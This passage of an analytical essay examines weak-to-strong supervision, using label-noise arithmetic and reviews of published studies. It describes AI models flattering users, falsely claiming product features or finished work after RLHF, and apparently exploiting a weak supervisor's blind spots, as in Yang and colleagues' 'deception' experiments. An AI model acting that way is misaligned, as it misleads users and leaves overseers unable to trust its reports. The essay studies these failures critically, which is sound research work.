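The share recovered compares a student with its supervisor, but not with the same student before training, so it can be positive even when training does harm. Suppose an untrained student is right 80% of the time, its supervisor 60%, and a copy trained on right answers 90%. If training on the supervisor's labels lowers the student to 75%, it has still recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. Burns and colleagues found such harm on chess, where some students trained with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same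 models without any training.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report all four accuracy figures, averaged over 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models. Before training, the students were right 75.1% of the time and their supervisors 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students to 82.5%, and training on right answers raised them to 86.3%. The supervisors' labels therefore recovered about 46% of the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and that of students trained on right answers.

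To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by which models could answer them. When the supervisor was wrong but the copy of the student trained on correct answers was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. These gains must have come from the student's own abilities. When the supervisor was right but the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned some things from the supervisor that training on correct answers did not bring out.

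If a student gains from combining its own knowledge with its supervisor's, it should gain more when the two make different mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. A simple measure of similarity is therefore

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

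If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a version of this measure that also accounts for the models' confidence. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this was due to differences in accuracy, and the correlation fell to −0.35 after adjusting for them. The correlation doesn't establish that similarity itself reduces the gains. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, one AI model may be less able to correct another's errors.

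### Noisy labels and uninformative ones

These averages don't measure whether the students improved on cases where the labels were uninformative. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 snippets and gets 70 right. It might be right on 40 and no better than a coin flip on the other 60, or it might have a 30% chance of mislabeling each snippet. In either case, a student that gets 85 right has recovered half the gap between 70 and 100.

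In the coin-flip case, even a student that is right on all 40 cases its supervisor can judge must be right on 45 of the other 60, where guessing would give 30. The student has therefore extended what it learned to cases the supervisor cannot judge. But if the flip rate is 0.3 throughout, every label is informative, and the student may only have averaged out the noise. That would be useful, but it would not be evidence about cases the supervisor cannot judge.

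The 71.9% figure from Goel and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. A supervisor with a flip rate of 0.3 on every snippet is still wrong on about 30 of them, and selecting those afterward doesn't mean the supervisor was unable to judge them. The supervisors in these experiments also tended to be fairly good at their tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their weak model partly because it beat random guessing.

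A better test would separate the cases by how informative the labels are. Burns and colleagues found that their supervisors' confidence was usually well calibrated, meaning answers given with 50% confidence were right about half the time. The student's accuracy on those answers would be much more relevant than its overall accuracy. Another option is to leave some cases unlabeled, so the supervisor's labels can't contain information about them.

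### Which mistakes a student copies

A weak model usually gives the same label whenever it sees the same snippet, so its mistakes aren't literally random. But a mistake is effectively random for the student if nothing the student can easily learn predicts it.

Suppose two reviewers each label the same 100 unsafe snippets, 30 of which have a neat comment. Each wrongly marks 30 snippets "safe". One makes these mistakes at random, while the other is fooled by every neat comment. The student could learn either of two rules.

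| Rule | Labels it contradicts, random mistakes | Labels it contradicts, mistakes caused by comments |
|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 30 | 30 |
| "Unsafe" unless there is a neat comment | 42 | 0 |

Both reviewers are 70% accurate. When the mistakes are random, the comment rule contradicts about 42 of the 100 labels (21 on the commented snippets and 21 on the others), while the right rule contradicts about 30. The right rule fits better, and a student that learns it will be right on all 100 snippets. When comments cause the mistakes, the comment rule fits the labels perfectly, and a student that learns it will be right on only 70. More labels make it clearer which rule fits better, so they help the first student but not the second.

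Burns and colleagues found the same difference in a controlled experiment with science questions. They trained weak supervisors on only some of a large set of features from inside a language model. The student could use all the features, so it could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on its supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to produce the same accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels. They then randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up nearly as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

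In the main experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy was highest would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on preferences, but finding that point requires knowing the right answers.

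Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to do so. This suggests that a small language model's mistakes are hard for a larger one to learn. A person's mistakes may be easier, as Burns and colleagues concede. They tested an extreme case by putting the supervisor's label in the student's prompt. The share recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the method that adds the student's own answers. No real student is given its supervisor's judgment, but the result shows that students stop improving on a supervisor once its judgments become easy enough to predict.

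Some predictable mistakes come from the supervisor's own training. If that training included few examples from some group, the supervisor may rely on a shortcut that works for the majority but fails for that group. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study students trained on labels from such supervisors. When the student fails to improve, they propose retraining it on only the examples it is most confident about. This brought substantial gains and did not require knowing which group each example belonged to.

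### When similar cases correct one another

A student can sometimes correct a mistake because it treats the mislabeled case like others that have correct labels. Suppose ten unsafe snippets are rewrites of the same program. The reviewer labels eight correctly, mislabels one and leaves one blank. A student that gives all ten the same answer will contradict one label if it answers "unsafe" and eight if it answers "safe". Training therefore favors "unsafe", which is also the right answer for the mislabeled snippet and the blank one.

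This can go wrong in two ways. If the reviewer had mislabeled five of the nine, the student would be wrong on all ten and do worse than the reviewer. And if the student could tell the mislabeled snippet from the others, it could fit every label and would not correct the reviewer's mistake.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. Two cases are neighbors here if a small change, such as a paraphrase, turns one into the other. The theorem applies separately to each group of cases that share a right answer, and it assumes that the supervisor mislabels less than half of each group. It also assumes a property called expansion, measured by a number c. Any large enough set containing a fraction p of the correctly labeled cases must have more than a fraction c × p of the mislabeled ones as neighbors. With c = 0.8,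 for example, half of the correctly labeled cases must have more than 40% of the mislabeled ones as neighbors.

Let α be the supervisor's error rate. If the student always gives neighbors the same answer and doesn't contradict too many labels, then

student's error rate ≤ share of labels it contradicts + α × (1 − 1.5c).

A high c makes mistakes harder to copy, because a student that copies one must also contradict the correct labels on neighboring cases. Another version of the theorem requires only that the student give most cases the same answer it gives most of their neighbors.

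Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. It left all other reviews unlabeled. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained model that represents text by its meaning. The student's figures are the worst of five runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
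|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error rate (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Labels the student contradicted | 12% | 29% |
| Student's error rate on labeled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error rate on unlabeled reviews | 16% | 29% |

For negative reviews, the formula limits the student's error rate to at most 9%, below the supervisor's 11%. For positive reviews, the limit is 37%, above the supervisor's 33%, so the formula doesn't guarantee improvement. The student did in fact do better than the supervisor on negative reviews and slightly worse on positive ones.

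The last row is the most relevant to cases the supervisor cannot judge, because it covers reviews the supervisor did not label. The student's error rates on these reviews were still well below the 50% expected from guessing. This required a student that already grouped reviews by meaning. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could fit every label by looking for "incredible" and "horrible", but would then have no basis for classifying the unlabeled reviews.

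Whether the theorem's conditions hold for the code reviewer's 20 snippets depends on which other snippets resemble them. If the reviewer can't judge any of those either, the 20 have no correctly labeled neighbors and the theorem doesn't apply. A developer can't settle this by measuring c, because that requires knowing which labels are wrong.

### Disagreement as a sign of improvement

If a student improves by refusing to copy mistakes, the amount by which it disagrees with its supervisor might indicate how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result of this kind for tasks where the answer is a number. With every quantity measured as an average squared difference,

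student's error ≤ supervisor's error − student's disagreement with its supervisor.

Suppose two snippets both have a true risk score of 6, and the supervisor scores them 5 and 9. The student can't distinguish them in any relevant way, so it must give them the same score, and 7 fits the labels best. Measured by mean squared difference, the supervisor's error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, its disagreement with the student is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and the student's error is 1.

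The proof treats each set of scores as a point in space. Training moves the student to the reachable point closest to the supervisor's. The proof assumes that the student can also reach the correct scores, and that it can learn any mixture of two rules it could learn separately. The second assumption holds if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, as is common for small adaptations. Under these assumptions, the lines from the student's point to the supervisor's and to the correct one meet at a right angle or a wider one. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor's point to the correct one is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

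A supervisor's systematic errors can pass to the student unchanged. If the supervisor scores both snippets 9, the student does too, so their disagreement is 0 and the student's error is 9, the same as the supervisor's. The same happens if the student can predict its supervisor's judgments exactly.

Disagreement can also mean that the student has become worse. Suppose the true scores are 6 and 2, and the supervisor gives exactly those. A student that must score both snippets equally will give both a 4. It disagrees with its supervisor by 4, as in the first example, but now its error is 4 and the supervisor's is 0. The theorem doesn't apply, because the student couldn't have learned the correct scores. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the improvement closely matched the disagreement. A developer can measure disagreement without knowing the right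 answers, but can interpret it as improvement only with other grounds for thinking that the student can represent the truth.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student sometimes improves on its supervisor because it was trained with a larger penalty on large weights. Developers often add this penalty to stop a model from fitting noise. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, its labels contain noise that a student with a larger penalty can smooth out. In their simplest setting, the student can never beat a supervisor whose penalty was already large enough.

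They also analyze a task with an easy part specific to that task and a hard part common to many tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. A student that has already learned the hard part in pretraining can learn the easy part from the supervisor's labels and keep what it knows about the hard part. In this setting, the labels only have to indicate which task the student is doing.

One method found by the agents of Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which recovered 0.93 of the gap, uses weak labels partly in this way. It first uses contrast-consistent search to find a feature inside the student that separates the two responses in each pair. The search can't determine which end of the feature means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. That choice needs labels that are right more often than not, but it affects the score of every case, including those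 where the label is wrong. The method then uses the weak labels again, mostly keeping those that match the feature.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization avoid the difficulty of telling noisy labels from uninformative ones, because the student trains only on easy cases and gets no labels for the hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used school and college science questions, trivia and math problems. They defined difficulty mainly in human terms, such as grade level or the number of reasoning steps. Their measure was

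supervision gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained),

where each term is accuracy on hard questions. This compares the student with its own untrained self, so it avoids the problem described earlier. If a model is right on 50% of hard questions untrained, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the measure is 0.8.

Llama 2 70B usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. As few as ten easy examples in the prompt could be enough, which suggests that they mostly brought out knowledge the model already had. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones when labelers made twice as many mistakes on the hard ones. However, the benefit shrank as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade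 ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They rated each question by how thousands of language models had done on it, using a method from educational testing:

probability of a right answer = σ(model's ability − question's difficulty).

They then divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Gains were largest near the training level and shrank with distance, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels but quickly got worse from about the middle of the scale. Math word problems were a partial exception. Qwen models generalized moderately on them, but Llama models generalized very little.

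Burns and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with chess puzzles, which are rated by how human players do on them. Training on puzzles rated 1300 or lower often helped on puzzles rated up to 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, it left the models no better than before, or slightly worse.

Kordi and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Hase and colleagues to the definition of difficulty. Human measures such as grade level mostly did not predict well which questions were hard for models. The "hard" questions in the earlier study may therefore have included many that were easy for the model. This can't be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues found that their model was less accurate on questions people find harder. The training also differed. Hase and colleagues used prompts or small adjustments with at most a few hundred examples, whereas Kordi and colleagues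 changed all the weights and went through the data five times, which may have damaged abilities the models already had.

For a human supervisor, the human definition of difficulty is the relevant one because it better reflects which cases people can label. There is more hope for snippets that are too hard for the reviewer but fairly easy for the model, and the study by Hase and colleagues is good evidence about these. The study by Kordi and colleagues is better evidence about snippets that are also hard for the model, where labels on easy cases seem to help little.

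In all of these studies, though, someone could label the hard cases, because otherwise the experimenters could not have scored the models' answers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as open scientific questions. They also could not rule out that their models had seen the test questions during pretraining.

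### What the link must be like

Labels can therefore shape a student's behavior on cases the supervisor can't judge, but only through something that links those cases to others where the labels are informative. Four conditions should hold for the link to favor right answers.

1. The student treats the uncheckable cases like some of the checkable ones.
2. Whatever the cases have in common determines the right answer in both.
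3. On the checkable cases involved, the labels favor the right answer overall.
4. No rival pattern fits the labels as well and is as easy for the student to learn.

Suppose one of the 20 snippets contains a common memory error in a function too long for the reviewer to follow. The reviewer has caught the same error in shorter functions, and the student learned in pretraining what such errors look like. The first three conditions hold, so the student has a good chance of answering "unsafe".

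Another of the 20 snippets downloads a file from a server and runs it. The student may treat it like similar snippets that the reviewer correctly marked "safe" because they used a trusted server. The second condition fails because the same code can be safe with one server and dangerous with another. A stronger link would only make the student more confident in an answer that could be wrong.

The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, because a student that predicts the reviewer's judgments would fit the labels on the shorter functions just as well. EleutherAI concludes that even when a student generalizes as intended, confirming it requires a source of right answers more reliable than the supervisor's judgment.

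## Competing objectives

Training rarely rewards correctness alone. For example, a reward for not delaying software releases always favors the answer "safe". When the reviewer can judge a snippet, the labels counteract this reward, and the flip rate determines how strongly.

### How much pressure a label can resist

Take an unsafe snippet, and suppose each disagreement with the reviewer's label costs the student 1. The right answer, "unsafe", disagrees with the label with probability η, so its expected cost is η. The wrong answer, "safe", has an expected cost of 1 − η. If a competing objective pays λ for answering "safe", the cost of the wrong answer falls to 1 − η − λ. Training then favors the wrong answer when

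λ > 1 − 2η.

| Flip rate η | Expected cost of the right answer | Expected cost of the wrong answer, before any payment | Payment above which the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If labels are right 90% of the time, training favors the correct answer as long as a competing objective's reward for the wrong answer is less than 80% of the penalty for disagreeing with a label. If labels are right 60% of the time, that threshold falls to 20%, and if they are no better than coin flips, any positive reward for the wrong answer is enough to make training favor it.

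Statisticians use the same quantity to measure how much worse a classifier does than the best possible one. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) add |2η − 1| for each case where the classifier differs from the best one, where their η is the probability of one of the two labels. Cases where η is exactly one half add nothing, so they can be left out of a theory that scores answers against labels, but they still matter to a developer who cares about the right answers.

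If the student can tell a group of cases apart from the rest, the threshold for that group depends on the reviewer's flip rate within it, not on the reviewer's average. The earlier reviewer who wrote "safe" on 60% of unsafe snippets has a flip rate of 0.6 on those snippets, so the threshold is −0.2 and the wrong answer wins even with no extra reward. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each approved answer, the threshold is the grader's J, which was about 0.91 for the CodeContests tests that Xu and colleagues measured. But the threshold is zero for a program whose only bug is never covered by the tests.

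Collecting more labels helps only if they are informative. With a flip rate of 0.4, a majority of three independent labels is wrong 35% of the time, and a majority of fifteen is wrong 21% of the time. The threshold therefore rises from 0.2 with one label to 0.30 with three and 0.57 with fifteen. With a flip rate of 0.5, the majority is still wrong half the time, and the threshold stays at zero.

Under log loss, a small payment can decide the answer without making the student confident in it. Suppose the competing objective consists of extra labels, all "safe", with a total weight of λ for every 1 of the reviewer's. On an unsafe snippet, the confidence in the right answer that minimizes the loss is

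(1 − η) / (1 + λ).

The student's confidence in "unsafe" falls below one half at the same threshold, λ > 1 − 2η. With λ at 0.1 and a flip rate of 0.1, its confidence falls from 90% to 82%, and it still answers correctly. With a flip rate of 0.5, its confidence falls only from 50% to 45%, but a student that gives the answer it finds more probable will now say "safe" every time.

In practice a tiny payment may not be enough, because developers often penalize the student for moving away from the model it started as. In the standard version of RLHF, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

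odds of the wrong answer after training = odds before × e^((λ − (1 − 2η)) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a student starts with a 5% chance of answering wrongly, the payment is 0.1 and β is 0.05. With coin-flip labels, its chance of a wrong answer rises to 28%. With a flip rate of 0.4, it falls below 1%. If β is only 0.02, the coin-flip figure is 89%. A student that starts out with a strong tendency to answer correctly can therefore withstand some pressure even without informative labels. How much depends on how far training moves it.

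### Conflicts in ordinary training

Developers have good reasons to want most competing objectives. A fuller answer to a question about chemicals may be more helpful but more dangerous. Penalizing slow answers encourages a model to skip checks, and penalizing long ones encourages it to leave out qualifications. People like to hear that a job is finished, so a coding model may be rewarded for reporting success when some of the work is missing. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that a model sometimes optimizes for the wrong objective while its final output still looks correct. The broken promises that Højmark and colleagues measured came from a conflict between honesty and finishing a task.

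These objectives usually agree with correctness, since a correct answer can also be quick and short. When they disagree, the result depends on their relative weights. Suppose 80% of a student's reward comes from a grader who tries to judge correctness and 20% from users who always prefer a flattering wrong answer. The wrong answer wins when 0.2 > 0.8 × (1 − 2η), which requires the grader's flip rate, η, to be above about 0.38. If the users' share rises to 40%, a flip rate above about 0.17 is enough. For flip rates between these two thresholds, the larger users' share makes the wrong answer win even though the grader is no less accurate.

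Something similar may have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It made this diagnosis after the fact and did not isolate how much the ratings contributed.

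*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on what happens when the people giving feedback can't check a claim. Users of an AI shopping assistant could see only the price of each product, while the assistant also had a table of product features, which was sometimes incomplete. The experimenters measured how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, before and after RLHF training for immediate user satisfaction.

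| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A user who sees only the price cannot tell a true "yes" from a false one, so their satisfaction at that moment provides little information about whether the feature is present. The threshold is therefore close to zero. A "yes" also pleases the user more than a "no", so the reward for saying it is positive. The model moved toward "yes" in all three conditions, which made it more accurate where the feature was present.

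Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed by asking it multiple-choice questions and reading the probabilities it gave to the options. These estimates changed much less than its claims did. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. These probabilities are a rough measure of belief, but a simple loss of knowledge would not easily explain the result.

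### Harmlessness taught by a weak model

Liang and colleagues trained their model mainly for satisfaction. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead set two objectives against each other and asked where the student's performance suffers. They adapted Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong design. A small model taught a larger one, the student, to pick the less harmful of two responses to a prompt, while a second objective pulled the student away from that goal.

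They took three sets of 4,000 examples from a harmlessness dataset. They trained the supervisor and a reference copy of the student on the first set, with correct labels. The supervisor labeled the second set for the student's training, and the third was for testing. The main models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. In the initial experiments, each student learned to score responses, as a reward model does, using the supervisor's probabilities as training targets.

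Yang and colleagues trained students under three conditions.

- Without conflict, the student learned only from the supervisor's labels.
- Under explicit conflict, it also received a reward for favoring the harmful response, but only on examples where it already gave the harmless one less than 50%.
- Under implicit conflict, it also trained on 4,000 correctly labeled examples of helpful responses.

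They then found the test cases that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these lost cases that the student should have known and the supervisor did not:

deception score = lost cases where the reference copy is confident and the supervisor is not / all lost cases.

"Confident" means assigning the correct response a probability of at least 75%. If a student gets 200 cases wrong because of the conflict and 60 of them meet the condition, the score is 0.3.

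All the scores in the initial experiments were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores rose with the gap in ability between student and supervisor. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models directly on the supervisor's choices, without its probabilities. These experiments added Mistral 7B, and a supplementary set included models up to Llama 3 70B. A small test with honesty in place of harmlessness, using 400 training labels from the supervisor, also produced positive scores.

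Yang and colleagues suggest that strong students detect where their supervisor's knowledge ends and sacrifice performance there. A simpler explanation, based on the threshold, is that a competing objective most easily changes a model's behavior where the labels constrain it least. Both explanations predict high scores, so distinguishing them depends on the details of the experiments.

### What the deception scores measure

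A supervisor that gives the correct response less than 75% of the time can still be informative. If its labels on some group of cases are right 70% of the time, they provide 0.12 bits each and can outweigh a competing reward of up to 0.4. The group that Yang and colleagues call unknown to the supervisor also includes cases where it is confidently wrong. In those cases the labels favor the harmful response, and a student that gives that response may be copying its supervisor. The score therefore combines cases where the labels weakly oppose the harmful response, cases where they don't oppose it, and cases where they favor it.

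In the explicit conflict, the same label can lead a student to either answer, depending on where the student starts. Suppose the supervisor gives the harmless response a probability w. A student that gives it more than 50% receives no competing reward, so its loss is lowest when it matches w. For a student below 50%, with the conflict at the strength Yang and colleagues mainly used, the loss is lowest at w / 1.5. If w is 0.6, a student that starts above 50% settles at 60%, and one that starts below settles at 40%. If w is 0.9, the loss for a student that starts below 50% would be lowest at 60%, so training pushes the student past 50% and up to 90%.

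The boundary between these outcomes is a supervisor confidence of 0.75, which corresponds to the threshold 1 − 2η = 0.5. By coincidence, Yang and colleagues also count a case as unknown to the supervisor when its confidence is below 0.75. On training examples, the explicit conflict can therefore keep a student giving the harmful answer only in cases that the score classifies as unknown to the supervisor. This design explains part of a high score, but not all of it, because the test cases were different from the training examples and cutoffs of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 gave a similar pattern. The explicit conflict is also artificial because it uses the correct answers to identify which wrong answers to reward. An ordinary competing objective rewards some other property, such as brevity.

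The implicit conflict is better evidence. The helpful examples come from a separate dataset, so they influence the student's judgments of harm only through generalization. The design includes no instruction for the student to give way where its supervisor is unsure.

Even so, a high score might only mean that the student was already unsure about those cases. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to steal electricity. GPT-2, the supervisor, gave the harmless response a probability of 43%, so its label favored the harmful one. The reference copy of the student, Mistral 7B, gave the harmless response 99%. The student trained on GPT-2's labels without the conflicting objective gave it only 53%, and adding the helpful examples lowered this to 30%. Weak supervision had already removed most of the student's confidence, so a moderate further drop was enough to change its answer.

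Almost any change to training, including a different random seed, could change the outcome of a case that stands at 53%. Such cases probably cluster where the supervisor's labels give little guidance. Repeating the training without a conflict would show how many cases are lost by chance and where they fall, but Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost. They compared the score with the share of all test cases that the student knew and the supervisor did not. With the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, the score grew faster than this share as students became stronger, which they took as a sign that stronger students are more prone to deceive. This trend shows that the losses were not spread evenly over the test set, but unsteady answers could also produce it.

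Yang and colleagues also looked for deception without any conflict, by comparing students trained on weak labels with students trained on correct ones. Many of the additional errors were again in cases where the student should have known the correct answer and the supervisor did not. But the supervisor's labels are also most often wrong in these cases, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate copied mistakes from deception.

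The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the word "deception" suggests. When a second objective lowers a student's performance, a substantial part of the loss is on cases that the student could have learned to judge but that its supervisor could not reliably teach.

### Why filtering the labels did not help

If wrong and uncertain labels reveal the supervisor's limits, removing them should reduce deception. Yang and colleagues tested this under the implicit conflict by keeping only the examples where the supervisor assigned the correct response a probability of at least 75%, and reducing the helpful examples to the same number. The deception scores did not reliably improve. Yang and colleagues suggested that students detect the extent of their supervisor's knowledge through a deeper mechanism, perhaps from which topics remain in the data.

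Filtering makes supervision cleaner where it was already good, but adds no information about the cases it removes. If the labels on a group of cases had a flip rate of 0.4, they could offset a competing reward of 0.2, and removing them also removes that offset. Removing labels that were mostly wrong does help, but only because they no longer push the student toward the wrong answer. In both situations, no labels remain on the removed cases to counter the competing objective directly, so the outcome depends on how the student extrapolates from the remaining examples.

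The argument doesn't strictly rule out an improvement, since extrapolation from cleaner labels could have protected the removed cases, but it does explain why there was no reason to count on one. The score is also a share of losses, so it would have stayed the same if filtering had halved the losses everywhere.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to uncertain labels by multiplying the loss on each one by |2w − 1|, where w is the supervisor's confidence. If that confidence is well calibrated, this factor equals 1 − 2η wherever the label is more likely right than wrong. With the competing objective unchanged, the labels' resistance therefore becomes (1 − 2η)². At a flip rate of 0.1 it falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and at 0.4 it falls from 0.2 to 0.04, so the method weakens supervision proportionally more where it was weaker to begin with. The method had little effect on the scores.

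It worked better to put a model of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student, as Burns and colleagues had done on chess. This consistently lowered the scores for Mistral 7B, though much of the problem remained. Unlike filtering, it can add information, because the intermediate model has its own knowledge from pretraining and can label some cases that the original supervisor could not.

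### Confident errors in the supervisor's blind spots

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use a stricter measure, which excludes cases where the supervisor is confidently wrong. With their main setting, it is

blind-spot score = errors where the student gives the right response less than 25% and the supervisor gives it between 25% and 75% / all the student's errors.

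They also report a broader score that includes errors where the supervisor gave the right response less than 25% probability. The difference between the two scores is the share of the student's errors on which both models were confidently wrong.

Osooli and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 8 billion as the student. They trained each model either on example answers or by reinforcement learning, and tried all four combinations on two datasets about harmful responses. They used 5,000 examples each for training the supervisor, training the student and testing.

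| Supervisor's training → student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF: blind-spot score | PKU-SafeRLHF: broader score | HH-RLHF: blind-spot score | HH-RLHF: broader score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples → examples | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.138 |
| Examples → reinforcement | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.162 | 0.238 |
| Reinforcement → examples | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.132 |
| Reinforcement → reinforcement | 0.457 | 0.486 | 0.073 | 0.300 |

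On PKU-SafeRLHF, the blind-spot score was highest when both the supervisor and the student were trained by reinforcement learning. On HH-RLHF, with the student's training method held the same, a supervisor trained on examples led to a higher score than one trained by reinforcement learning. Osooli and colleagues conclude that the supervisor's training affects where its blind spots lie. The broader score, by contrast, is highest on both datasets when both models are trained by reinforcement learning. On HH-RLHF, though, the supervisor was also confidently wrong in about three-quarters of the errors in that figure. These errors look more like inherited mistakes than like the student exploiting the supervisor's uncertainty.

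Across the eight settings, the blind-spot score correlated strongly (rank correlation 0.93) with how much the student's confidence varied when the experimenters repeated the supervisor's labeling. Osooli and colleagues call this exploratory. The way the two measures are defined may also link them, because both are high only if the student's confidence moves well away from one half.

A more serious problem is that the students could hardly do the task. They were wrong on between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test examples, an accuracy of 44% to 53%, which is about what guessing would give. The confidence figures are based on how likely a model is to write each response, which may have little to do with whether it can recognize the safer one. So there is little reason to think the students knew the right answers and withheld them. Osooli and colleagues themselves present the score as a way to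 find risky regions, not as proof of strategic intent.

They also added no competing objective, so their results do not test the threshold. The results do show that confident errors can be concentrated where a supervisor is uncertain even without a competing objective, and that the frequency of these errors can vary by a factor of more than 200 depending on the training method.

### The same pattern without intent

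A student too simple to have intentions can produce the pattern that Yang and colleagues call deception. One such student is a table with 100 entries, one for each code snippet, where each entry is the probability of answering "safe". The reviewer's flip rate is 0.1 on 80 of the snippets and 0.5 on the other 20, and answering "safe" always earns an extra 0.1. Training adjusts each entry separately over many rounds of fresh labels.

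On the 80 snippets that the reviewer can judge, the threshold is 0.8, so the extra reward for answering "safe" is too small to matter and the table learns the right answers. On the 20 that the reviewer can't judge, the threshold is zero, and the table learns to answer "safe" every time. If 12 of those 20 are safe, the table gets the other eight wrong. It contains no plan and no information about the reviewer, and each entry has changed only in response to the average push on it.

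Real students share weights between cases, so they can show this pattern only if they can tell the two groups of snippets apart. Suppose a student can't, and the same proportion of each group is unsafe. The average flip rate is then 0.18 and the threshold is 0.64, so the reward of 0.1 is too small to change the student's rule. If that rule is right for both groups, it also answers the 20 snippets correctly. A more capable student may detect a feature that the 20 share, such as very long functions, and learn a separate rule for them. The reward then changes its answers on exactly those snippets. This could help explain why deception scores rise with the gap between student and supervisor, without assuming that stronger students are more inclined to deceive.

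A student that deliberately exploited its reviewer's ignorance would make the same eight mistakes, so the mistakes alone can't show whether there was any intent. An experimenter could test for intent by changing what the student believes about the reviewer's abilities while keeping the training labels the same. A student acting on those beliefs should change its answers, while the table's answers would stay the same. The experimenter could change the beliefs with contrasting documents, as Højmark and colleagues did to alter models' beliefs about their grader.

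### Rewarding honesty separately

If conflicting objectives cause the harm, developers can try to remove the conflict from the reward. OpenAI's confession method has a model produce a second output that reports whether it broke instructions or took shortcuts in the first. According to OpenAI researchers quoted in Willison (2026), this second output earns reward only for honesty, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can earn more by admitting it. The researchers hypothesize that this will teach models to confess as honestly as possible.

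In terms of the threshold, the method is meant to bring λ to zero for the confession. With no competing reward, even a fairly unreliable grader, with a flip rate of 0.4, would give true confessions a higher expected reward than false ones. But if the grader cannot tell a true confession from a false one, the flip rate is 0.5 and the two earn the same expected reward. In that case, removing the competing reward only stops honesty from earning less than dishonesty. For honesty to earn more, the grader needs information about what the model actually did.

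## Good behavior on checked cases as evidence about the rest

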